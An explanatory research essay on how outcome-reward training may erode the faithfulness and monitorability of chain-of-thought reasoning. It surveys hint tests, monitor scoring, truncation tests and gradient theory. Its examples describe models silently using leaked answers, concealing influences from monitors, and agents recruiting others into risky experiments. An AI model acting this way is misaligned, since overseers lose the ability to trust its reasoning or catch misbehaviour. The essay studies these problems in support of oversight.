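# How much outcome-reward training process-supervised reasoning can take before it stops being faithful

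## Outcome rewards, process supervision and faithful reasoning

Many large language models now write out intermediate work, called the chain of thought, before they give an answer. It may run from two lines for a school arithmetic problem to many pages for a programming task. It is mostly in ordinary language, so people can read it, and they tend to take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

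Developers often teach this kind of reasoning in two stages. They first train the model on worked solutions, then have it attempt problems and reward it for correct results. The worked solutions shape the individual steps, but the later reward depends only on the result, which a model can reach by a route that doesn't appear in its chain of thought. How much of this result-only training can a model take before its chain of thought stops showing what drives its answers? Does any such loss grow measurably with the amount of training?

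### The two stages of training

In the first stage, imitation, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability the model assigns to each successive token of a worked solution, given the problem. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using about 7,100 training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with human-written solutions. They stopped after 70 updates, a little over two passes through the data, because the model's fit to held-out problems had begun to worsen.

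The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and the optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Uesato and colleagues used a simple version. They sampled 96 solutions to each problem from their model, discarded those with a wrong final answer, and trained the model on one of the rest, picked at random. They repeated this for up to five rounds.

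Newer training recipes work on a much larger scale, and the best-known published ones also reward results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two from Chinese developers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with fixed rules that checked the answer and the output format but not the content of the reasoning. Kimi K1.5's developers scored attempts largely by whether they reached a correct answer. When a program does the checking, as it can in mathematics or code, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

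An outcome reward depends only on the final result, but it still changes the chain of thought. The update raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including the reasoning, so training favours whatever text tends to come before right answers.

### What each kind of reward pays for

Process supervision trains a model by demonstrating or grading the intermediate steps as well as the result. The imitation stage is one form of it. In the graded form, a person or a process reward model (a second model that learns to score steps) grades each step.

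One GSM8K problem shows the difference. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12. Attempt B below, which Uesato and colleagues picked as an especially bad case, comes from a model they trained on final answers. The other three attempts are invented.

| Attempt | Chain of thought | Answer | Outcome reward | Step grades |
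|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. 6 × 2 = 12 masks in two days. | 12 | 1 | correct, correct |
| B | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. "There are 2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12. | 12 | 1 | correct, incorrect |
| C | 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. 6 × 2 = 14 masks in two days. | 14 | 0 | correct, incorrect |
| D | Word for word the same as A, but the prompt contained the answer and the model copied it. | 12 | 1 | correct, correct |

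The outcome reward gives A and B the same score. Step grades distinguish A from B and also show where the error in C occurs, which the outcome reward cannot do. Neither method distinguishes A from D.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's local correctness from labels for its expected contribution to the final answer. Under the second kind, the nonsense in attempt B could earn a good grade, since the attempt was on course for 12. Some step-level rewards are therefore closer to outcome rewards than their name suggests.

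### Four properties that come apart

"Good reasoning" can mean at least four things here. Step validity means that each written step is correct and follows from the earlier ones. Legibility is how well a reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought shows what produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader or a second model can use the chain of thought to determine a specified fact about the first model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test.

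Attempt D has valid steps but is unfaithful, and real models behave in ways that look similar. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave two models competition mathematics problems, with and without a line in the prompt that leaked the answer. GPT-4o got 18% right without the leak and 71% with it, but only 3% of its chains of thought acknowledged the line. So on roughly half of the problems, the model must have used the leak to get a correct answer without acknowledging it. They did not grade the intermediate steps, so nobody knows how many of those derivations had only valid steps.

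The form of the hint mattered too. When the prompt attributed the bare answer to a professor, Gemini 2 Flash never acknowledged it on these problems. When the prompt gave an arithmetic expression that evaluates to the answer, 78% of its chains did. A bare answer needs no working and an expression does, which may be why one of them showed up in the text. (For GPT-4o the rise was much smaller, from 4% to 14%.)

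Researchers disagree about how far a model's silence about a hint counts as unfaithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) presents evidence that hint tests overstate the problem, and argues that chains of thought can be reliable under more suitable tests. The leaked-answer case is still hard to explain as faithful reasoning, because the accuracy gain has no source other than the leaked answer.

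Conversely, a model can reason incorrectly and report its reasoning accurately. For example, it might misread the face-mask problem, add 3 and 2 to get 5 masks a day, answer 10, and write exactly that. For someone debugging the model, this report is more useful than attempt D.

Legible reasoning can also omit what led to the model's answer. In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a model that answers questions from documents sometimes wrote that it had found sufficient evidence, then refused to answer, citing a lack of relevant information. The chain of thought is easy to follow but doesn't explain the refusal. Legibility itself has no agreed measure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define it differently, and proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a person with the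 user's language skills can follow the reasoning unaided.

Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as on the text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, asked a jury of three language models to judge another model's analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. In one case, the model argued that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The argument fails because every function involved stops at the same null character. The jury accepted it unanimously, but two human reviewers rejected it. Across three models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. An unfaithful chain of thought cannot explain these failures, because the jury had all the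 information it needed to judge the analyses.

Li and colleagues also found that a monitor correctly identified the cases in which a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer. The chain of thought may therefore have contributed nothing to the monitor's success, and whether it was faithful remained unknown.

### Correct steps and true reports

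Let *x* be the problem, *c* the chain of thought, *y* the answer, and *h* the computation inside the network that produced *y*. An outcome reward is a function of *x* and *y*. Process supervision also scores each step of *c*, given the problem and the steps before it. Faithfulness is a relation between *c* and *h*, but neither reward depends on *h*. Attempts A and D have the same *c* and *y*, but differ in *h* and in a line of the prompt that has no bearing on whether 6 × 2 is 12. A grader who marks steps for correctness therefore has to give them the same marks.

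The instructions to annotators support this. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that expresses incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels. A step could get a positive label only if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and moved towards the solution. Neither team asked annotators whether the model had relied on a step, which the annotators could not have known.

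Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has safety advantages, since it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought" and encourages a process that people endorse. They used their step labels to rank solutions from a fixed model and ran no reinforcement learning, so they did not test this claim on a model in training. Their argument also concerns whether people endorse the reasoning, rather than whether it reports what caused the model's answer. Uesato and colleagues were more guarded, and warned that written reasoning need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which may happen in the network's activations.

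So a model that has learned to reason from good steps may not be faithful when outcome training begins, and there is direct evidence that ordinary models often are not. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, and found that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied models that switch to a hinted option and then write a justification that omits the hint. Their probes could predict this behavior before the first token of the chain of thought.

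Even good demonstrations do not guarantee valid steps. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch, without any outcome reward, on synthetic word problems whose every step a program can check. The training solutions were all valid and contained nothing unnecessary. On problems like those in training, correct answers and valid steps almost always occurred together. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations while the training problems needed at most 15, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. More than half of those derivations had correct syntax and arithmetic and were invalid only because a step used the wrong quantities.

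Still, there is reason to expect a good deal of faithfulness. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing down the steps, its answer probably depends at least partly on those steps. Another experiment by Puduppully and colleagues fits this. They trained a model on solutions from different problems, so that its chain of thought was always irrelevant. It still correctly answered nearly every problem with up to four operations. At fifteen operations it got about 20% right, compared with 99% for the model trained on proper solutions and about 15% for always guessing zero. Meaningful working is evidently necessary only for the longer problems.

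But text can be useful without being a derivation that a reader could check. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled 10% of the tokens in the training solutions, the model was as accurate as before, even on the hardest problems, but none of its chains of thought passed the checker. They say that none of this measures faithfulness. The results do suggest that the starting level of faithfulness varies with difficulty, and that correct steps are most likely to have no effect on the answer when the problem is easy.

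### Who relies on the reading

Some readers don't need a model's reasoning to be faithful. A teacher who checks attempt D as a solution to the face-mask problem only needs the derivation to be valid, which it is even if the model copied the answer. Faithfulness matters to people who want to know whether the model cheats, or to predict how it will do on problems without a leaked answer.

Much of the current interest comes from that second group. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. Models now often work as agents, taking long series of actions with little supervision. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security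 Institute, says that language models are commonly used to review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both, in order to block harmful actions. The properties that make this possible are weakening in many respects, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

Investigators also use chains of thought after the fact. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation in which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, read the raw reasoning of a large group of interacting agents and reported that agents had recruited one another into risky experiments. Such conclusions assume that the reasoning text reflects, at least roughly, why the agents acted as they did.

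Developers also rely on chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability as a core part of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. The study found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains, and it predicts that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more capable.

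More process supervision is not an obvious remedy. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that process supervision may mean training the chain of thought itself, which could make it less useful to monitors. A model trained this way learns to write steps that graders rate highly. The brief leaves open whether process supervision might still be worth using.

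### Dose and response

The question can be framed in terms of dose and response, as in pharmacology. The dose is the amount of outcome training, measured for instance in training steps or sampled attempts, and the response is the change in faithfulness, legibility or monitorability after that dose. If *F*(0) is a model's faithfulness at the end of its process-supervised stage and *F*(*d*) is its faithfulness after a dose *d* of outcome training, the question is how *F*(*d*) − *F*(0) changes as *d* grows. It might fall steadily, or stay flat for a long time and then drop.

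Faithfulness might also rise during outcome training. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that outcome rewards alone did not ensure that the chain of thought mattered to the answer or that a reader could verify it. But when supervised learning came first, measures of both properties improved during later outcome training. Asking how much outcome training the reasoning can take assumes that faithfulness falls, which may not be true for some models and some amounts of training.

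How faithful a model's reasoning is before outcome training matters as much as how quickly faithfulness changes during training. If the model already settles on its answers before it writes out its reasoning, faithfulness has little room to fall, so a flat curve would be poor evidence that outcome training is harmless.

Uesato and colleagues ran an early experiment with the stages in the relevant order, imitation followed by outcome training. After imitation alone, their model gave a wrong final answer on 22.3% of test problems, and 11.4% of its correct answers contained at least one mistaken step. After outcome training was added, wrong answers fell to 20.2% and the share of correct answers with a mistaken step rose to 12.1%. That rise is not statistically significant, and it is small compared with the disagreement between annotators. The 12.1% would be 4.6% if both annotators had to flag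 a mistake and 19.6% if one was enough. A model given outcome training without the imitation stage had mistaken steps in 19.8% of its correct answers.

On these figures, a small amount of outcome-reward training did little visible damage to steps that a model had first learned from people. Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics was a favourable case, though, because wrong steps there usually lead to wrong answers, whereas in other domains bad behaviour can improve the measured result. They also compared only one amount of this training with none, and they measured step validity, which would have been the same if every correct solution had been an attempt D.

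## How the amount of training and the loss of faithfulness are measured

Plotting faithfulness against the amount of outcome training requires measuring both, and neither is easy to measure. Nobody can directly observe the full computation behind an answer, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. Training also changes other things that affect these tests, such as how many problems the model can solve and how consistently it answers, so a score can change even when the chain of thought is as faithful as before.

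### Hint tests

The leaked-answer experiment with GPT-4o was one form of hint test. In the version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours another option. They keep only the cases where the model switches to that option, and count how many of the chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

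Some switches have little to do with the hint overriding the model's own reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) removed questions the models could not solve unaided, which cut how often they followed complex hints by about half but made almost no difference for simple hints. *CRoS* (2026) gives wrong hints on questions the model otherwise gets right and makes the questions open-ended so that a guess is unlikely to match the hint. These precautions matter for training studies because outcome training usually increases the number of problems a model can solve.

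The result also depends on how admissions are identified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to classify 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. A search for set phrases found admissions in 74.4% of them. The same search backed by a panel of three language models found 82.6%, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found 69.7%. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with people, the search with the panel found 97.3% and Sonnet found 53.9%. This gap arises mainly because a chain can mention a professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. One model ranked first for faithfulness with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

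Admission rates also vary with the type of hint. With Sonnet as the judge, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 35.5% to 79.4% across five types. A study of training therefore has to keep the judge and the mix of hints fixed. Even then, a phrase search could show a fall in faithfulness when the model has only changed its wording.

A chain may also omit a hint simply because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. To test this, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* sampled many chains per question. For one small model, the chance that at least one of 16 hint-following chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But when the hint was in metadata or a visual marker, extra samples made little difference. Some omissions of the professor hint are therefore due to chance, but a monitor usually has only one chain to read and can still miss the hint's influence.

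### Which answers count

Suppose a researcher runs the same 1,000 hinted questions before and after outcome training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hint-driven answers | 100 | 40 |
| Chain of thought admits the hint | 50 | 10 |
| Chain of thought omits the hint | 50 | 30 |
| Admission rate | 50% | 25% |
| Unadmitted cases, as a share of all questions | 5% | 3% |

The model follows hints less often than before, so there are fewer cases of hidden influence even though the admission rate has halved. Taken alone, the drop in the admission rate would look like a serious loss of faithfulness.

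The rate could halve without the model becoming less candid on any question. Suppose training stopped the model from following the hint on 60 questions, and that it had admitted the hint on 40 of those and omitted it on 20. This leaves 10 admissions and 30 omissions, as in the table. Alternatively, the model may have stopped admitting hints that it still follows. Tracking individual questions can distinguish these explanations, but comparing totals can't. If the model also admitted the hint on 10 of the 40 remaining questions before training, the whole fall comes from the change in which questions are counted. If it admitted the hint on 20 of them, it has become less candid on the same questions. Answers vary between attempts, so this comparison needs several attempts per question.

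The admission rate helps readers decide how far to trust a chain of thought when a hint has driven the answer. Estimating how much hidden influence a system is under requires the count of unadmitted cases, so a study that reports only the rate is not enough for that purpose.

Tests without hints have the same problem. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts reasoning steps only in samples with a correct final answer, and describes this as standard practice. The set of samples tested therefore changes as training raises accuracy.

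### Scoring a monitor

An admission rate doesn't account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every chain of thought would catch every hint-driven answer but be useless. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracks two models through outcome training with g-mean², a score that penalizes false alarms. In its simple form, g-mean² is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. If a monitor flags 60 of 100 hint-driven answers and wrongly flags 10 of 100 others, it scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, because one of the two rates is 0.

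The full calculation has more parts. Let *p*₁ be how often the model gives the hinted answer when the hint is present, and *p*₀ how often it gives that answer anyway. The share of hinted answers attributable to the hint is then at least *e* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁. The score for each problem is

g-mean² = min(*f*/*e*, 1) × √(*n*₀ × *n*₁),

where *f* is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, *n*₀ is its true negative rate on prompts without the hint, and *n*₁ is its true negative rate when the hint is present but the model doesn't follow it.

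Dividing by *e* avoids penalizing the monitor for not flagging answers the model would have given without the hint. But it also means the score can change when the monitor's flags do not. Suppose *f* is 0.6 and both true negative rates are 0.9. If the model gives the hinted answer 50% of the time with the hint and 10% without it, *e* is 0.8 and the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. If training lowers the 10% to zero and changes nothing else, *e* rises to 1 and the score falls to 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

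The calculation also skips problems where the hint had no effect, and Xiong and colleagues dropped whole test sets where the effect was below 5%. The average can therefore cover different problems at different points in training, and g-mean² does not remove this selection problem.

It therefore helps to see the true positive and true negative rates separately. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), the true negative rate was at or near 1 for every model, so nearly all the differences in score came from the true positive rate. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared implicit nudges with explicit instructions to act on them. In one setting, the explicit version raised the detection rate by 11 points but g-mean² by only 0.01. Models that declined the instruction often still discussed it, and the monitor counted that as influence. In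 another setting, about 99% of the answers switched, which left 15 cases for estimating one of the true negative rates.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Other tests change the reasoning itself and check whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced several in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the chain of thought off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. They also paraphrased the chain, or replaced it with dots. On a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school-level science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model mostly reached its answers to those questions without the reasoning.

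These tests measure whether the model needs the text, which is only part of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) distinguishes three requirements. A chain is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if the prompt adds nothing relevant beyond it, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. Truncation tests necessity, while failing to mention a hint is a failure of completeness. A model may depend heavily on its written arithmetic and still omit the hint from which it got its target result.

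How much a model needs its written reasoning also depends on its ability. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models usually relied less on it, and that models relied less on it for easier addition problems. If outcome training makes a model better at answering without written reasoning, its truncation score will fall, even if its chain of thought still describes the computation correctly.

Cutting text also disrupts the format the model is used to. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Cutting its reasoning in half changed 27.7% of its decisions, but replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. They took the difference, 12.6 points, as the effect of the content. Without the filler comparison, the 27.7% would have looked like evidence that the decisions depended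 on what the reasoning said.

Some researchers compare whole answer distributions with and without access to the reasoning, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Jia and colleagues found this unreliable. The KL measure of necessity ranked two models in the opposite order from judges, who had found that one model acknowledged hints in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%. A related KL measure of completeness was erratic when the model was nearly certain of its answer, which is common late in training. Jia and colleagues prefer to measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representations of the prompt and the reasoning.

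### Swapping the conclusion

Reasoning models usually write a long draft and then a separate answer, sometimes with a short explanation. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the end of the draft with a different conclusion and checks what the model answers. Draft-answer consistency is the share of cases in which the answer matches the new conclusion. Draft reliance is the share in which the model gives the same answer whether it must respond immediately or may write an explanation first.

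In one example, a question about the percentage of Tunisians with some characteristic, the altered draft ended by choosing option B, 39%. The model answered B when forced to answer immediately, but A, 24%, when it could explain itself first. It failed on both measures because its explanation contained reasoning that was not in the draft.

But a model may be right to depart from a bad conclusion in its draft, as Xiong and colleagues acknowledge. This is a serious problem for studies of outcome training, because rewarding correct answers might teach a model to overrule false conclusions. One model's consistency on general-knowledge questions was 81.8%, against 49.6% for a version with further outcome training. The lower score could mean either that the second model is less faithful to its drafts or that it is better at catching errors.

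### Predicting the model's other answers

If a chain of thought gives the real basis for a decision, it should help a reader predict the model's decisions in similar cases. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by showing other language models a question and a model's answer to it, with and without the chain of thought, and having them predict the model's answer to a related question. The score is the fraction of the gap to perfect prediction that the chain closes, so a chain that raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.25.

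Inconsistent answers limit this score. If a model gives its most common answer to a question only 60% of the time, no explanation can help a reader predict its answer to that question with more than 60% accuracy. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models with rewards for both correctness and brevity. Before training, one of them relied on blood glucose to predict diabetes. After training, its chains still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its score from 76.7% to 11.8%. The explanations became less useful for predicting the model's answers, but they may be no worse as accounts of any single answer. Similarly, training that makes answers more consistent could raise the score even if the explanations stay the same.

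### Reference answers and ratings

Judging each step against a reference solution measures whether the step is valid, so it can't detect a loss of faithfulness like the one that separates attempt D from attempt A. Comparing a model's stated reason for a decision with a reference reason has the same weakness. The conversations that Mendi and Bent used come with a recorded reason for speaking up, such as correcting a factual error. The model's stated reason matched the recorded one 37.8% of the time before training and 42.5% after training on accuracy alone. Mendi and Bent caution that this increase doesn't show greater faithfulness, since the model may just have learned to name the right reason. The categories of reasons were also hard to apply. Two human annotators chose the same one for only 38.3% of the examples.

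Ratings of how readable or informative a chain looks are easy to collect, but they may start too high to rise much. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), an untrained base model scored between 3.5 and 3.9 out of 4 for monitorability on three sets of questions. On a set of programming problems, where the study measured detection directly, recall was 1.4%. Training for monitorability raised that recall to 37.4%, while the ratings on the question sets rose by less than 0.2. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a high rating on one task doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch anything on another.

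### Measures of dose

Training steps are the easiest unit to count, but they vary greatly in size. In their 2026 study of monitorability, Xiong and colleagues trained for 800 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of about 1.6 million attempts. Mendi and Bent trained for 150 steps, with 16 problems per step and 8 attempts at each, for a total of 19,200. Each step in the first study involved 16 times as many attempts as a step in the second.

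Counting attempts corrects for this, but the model doesn't learn from every attempt. Both studies used a common method that compares attempts at the same problem. If all of them earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. In Mendi and Bent's experiment, this happened at first in about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts. More varied sampling and larger groups reduced that to about 3 in 16. The effective amount of training therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the particular model. Xiong and colleagues trained one model for 400 steps on easy mathematics problems and, separately, for 400 steps on hard ones. The average g-mean² was 0.39 after the easy problems and 0.21 after the hard ones.

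KL divergence can also serve as a measure of dose, by comparing the trained model's outputs with those of the starting model. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of

log π*_d*(*c*, *y* | *x*) − log π₀(*c*, *y* | *x*),

where π₀ is the starting model and π*_d* is the model after dose *d*. This has the advantage of measuring how much the model has changed, and it ignores attempts that taught it nothing. But it says nothing about the direction of the change. A model that has switched to a terser style and one that has stopped mentioning hints could be equally far from where they started. Length matters too. A difference of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token chain and 80 over an 8,000-token one.

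Compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is useful for budgeting. It rises with the size of the model and the length of its attempts, and it includes the operations used on attempts that led to no update.

The last measure concerns the kind of pressure more than its amount: the share of reward variation that depends directly on the reasoning text. If the reward *R* is a fixed function of the problem, chain and answer, this share is

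E[Var(*R* | *x*, *y*)] / E[Var(*R* | *x*)],

the variation that remains among attempts with the same answer, divided by all the variation among attempts at the same problem. For a pure outcome reward the share is zero, however long training lasts.

In many supposedly pure outcome-reward recipes, the share of variation in reward that comes from the reasoning text is slightly above zero. Xiong and colleagues, for example, added a bonus of 0.1 for putting the reasoning in the required format. Suppose that half the attempts at a problem are correct and that, independently, 90% earn the bonus. The bonus then accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in reward. If 99% are correct instead, it accounts for about 8%. The reward formula is the same in both cases, but the pressure on the text relative to the answer is greater in the second.

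Within a single training run with fixed settings, steps, attempts and compute rise more or less together, so any of them can serve as the horizontal axis of a graph. None of them provides a common scale for comparing models, because models differ in how difficult the problems are for them, how long their reasoning chains are, and how much outcome training they have already received. Earlier outcome training is easy to overlook because the starting model is often a released reasoning model or a smaller model trained to imitate one. The experiment's zero point may therefore come after a large amount of outcome training that nobody outside the developer can measure.

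### What a dose-response claim needs

A claim that more outcome training causes a particular change in faithfulness needs at least five things.

1. One starting model. If two released models differ in their original training data as well as in their outcome training, a difference in faithfulness could come from either.

2. Several doses. A comparison of "before" and "after" fits a steady decline, a sudden drop, or a rise followed by a larger fall. The early part of a run needs particular attention: Xiong and colleagues found larger gains in monitorability in the first 300 steps than in the next 500.

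3. An untreated arm. At a minimum, this is the starting model, tested again with the same questions, judge and sampling settings. A stronger control trains a second copy for the same number of steps without the outcome reward, for instance on more worked solutions. This separates the effect of the reward from the effect of training in general.

4. Repeated seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. Mendi and Bent trained on the same accuracy reward with three seeds and measured how much the content of the reasoning affected decisions. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant when judged on its own test items. Treated as three observations of the reward's effect, they average about 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.20 to 0.26. The starting model's value was 0.126, so these runs are compatible with anything from a complete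 loss to a doubling.

5. A measure that is not itself a training target. Mendi and Bent also tried paying the model extra when truncating its reasoning changed its decision. They point out that a model can earn this bonus by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever it says. In the same way, a model rewarded for mentioning hints might learn to mention them whether or not they mattered, and a hint test would then show an improvement that says little about faithfulness.

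## Theory: when outcome rewards should change the reasoning

The formula for the training update shows how an outcome reward changes the chain of thought and gives some idea of when the change should help or harm faithfulness.

### How the update reaches the chain of thought

For a problem *x*, a model writes a chain of thought *c* with probability π(*c*|*x*), then an answer *y* with probability π(*y*|*x*, *c*). Outcome training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the expected reward,

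*J* = Σ π(*c*|*x*) π(*y*|*x*, *c*) *R*(*y*),

where the sum runs over all possible chains and answers. The gradient ∇*J* is the change of parameters that raises *J* fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

∇*J* = E[(*R*(*y*) − *b*) × (∇log π(*c*|*x*) + ∇log π(*y*|*x*, *c*))].

Here *b* is a baseline, often the average reward of other attempts at the same problem. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the expected value, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1.

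The factor *R*(*y*) − *b* multiplies the chain's term as well as the answer's. Since log π(*c*|*x*) is a sum over the chain's tokens, every token gets the same factor. In attempt B at the face-mask problem, the nonsensical "There are 2 days in a day" gets as much credit as the correct multiplication before it. Attempts A and D have the same answer and therefore the same factor, so the formula doesn't directly reward the faithful one more.

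A chain does influence which answer follows it, though. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) averaged the formula over the answers a model might give after a particular chain, and found that the chain's effective reward is *q*(*c*), the probability that the model answers correctly after writing it. They turned this into a training method for problems with a single reference answer. The model writes only the reasoning, and the training program appends the reference answer and measures its probability.

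The answer's term can weaken the link between text and answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a chain ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Suppose the model still answers 6 after this chain 2% of the time. When it does, an outcome reward reinforces both the faulty chain and the jump from 7 to 6. The average push towards answering 6 after this chain has a weight of only 0.02, whereas two earlier methods that they criticise use a weight of 1 however bad the chain is. But the weight rises as the model gets better at answering correctly despite what it has written.

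### Which chains become more likely

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve the reasoning as well as the answers. Let *p* be the share of attempts with a correct chain, *u* the chance of a right answer after a correct chain, and *v* the chance after an incorrect one. With many attempts per problem, the average factor in the update approaches

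(1 − *p*)(*u* − *v*)/σ for correct chains and −*p*(*u* − *v*)/σ for incorrect ones,

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If *p* is 0.4, *u* is 0.9 and *v* is 0.3, these come to about +0.72 and −0.48. Correct chains become more likely whenever *u* is greater than *v*.

The algebra works for any feature of a chain. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" with "long" to explain why chains tend to get longer during outcome training. Replacing "correct" with "faithful" shows that outcome training makes faithful chains more common if they lead to right answers more often than unfaithful chains do.

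The condition probably holds on a problem that the model can only solve by writing out the steps. When the prompt leaks the answer and the model copies it regardless of what it writes in the chain, *u* equals *v*, and the reward has no systematic effect on whether the chain mentions the leak. The difference can also be negative. Suppose a model that mentions the leaked answer sometimes doubts it, then makes a mistake solving the problem itself. Chains that omit the leak would then earn more reward on average, even though nobody intended to penalise mentioning it. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the training problems, and theory does not give a single curve for how faithfulness declines as training continues.

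Wen and colleagues acknowledge that *u* may not exceed *v*, for instance if pretraining has left a model with a bias that happens to produce right answers. Outcome training would then reinforce faulty reasoning. Training on a problem also stops correcting the reasoning once every attempt reaches the right answer, even if some of the chains are wrong. After 180 steps of their training run, a 32-billion-parameter model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but another model judged that a substantial share of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

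### What decides between equally rewarded chains

Where the reward makes no distinction, other parts of the training setup do. One is the KL penalty, which many recipes subtract from the reward to keep the trained model close to its starting point. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible model under such a penalty. Written for a chain and an answer, it is

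π\*(*c*, *y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*c*, *y*|*x*) exp(*R*(*y*)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting model and λ is the strength of the penalty. Two attempts with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay where they were before training.

Suppose a prompt leaks the right answer, and the starting model copies it and says so in 10% of attempts, copies it silently in 30%, and gets the problem wrong in 60%. The table compares the optimum for λ = 0.5 with a toy model that has no penalty. The toy model has one adjustable parameter for each kind of attempt, and training follows the exact gradient until the model is right 83% of the time.

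| | Right, admits the leak | Right, silent | Wrong | Admission rate among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Optimum with KL penalty | 21% | 62% | 17% | 25% |
| No penalty, same accuracy | 12% | 71% | 17% | 14% |

With the penalty, the admission rate stays the same, but silent copying more than doubles because the model copies more often. Without the penalty, the admission rate also falls, because the gradient for each kind of attempt is proportional to how often the model makes it. When two kinds of attempt are equally rewarded, the more common one therefore grows faster. If the model had started out admitting the leak more than half the time, its admission rate would rise instead. The case without a penalty is realistic, since Zhou and colleagues used none, citing studies in which removing it made little difference.

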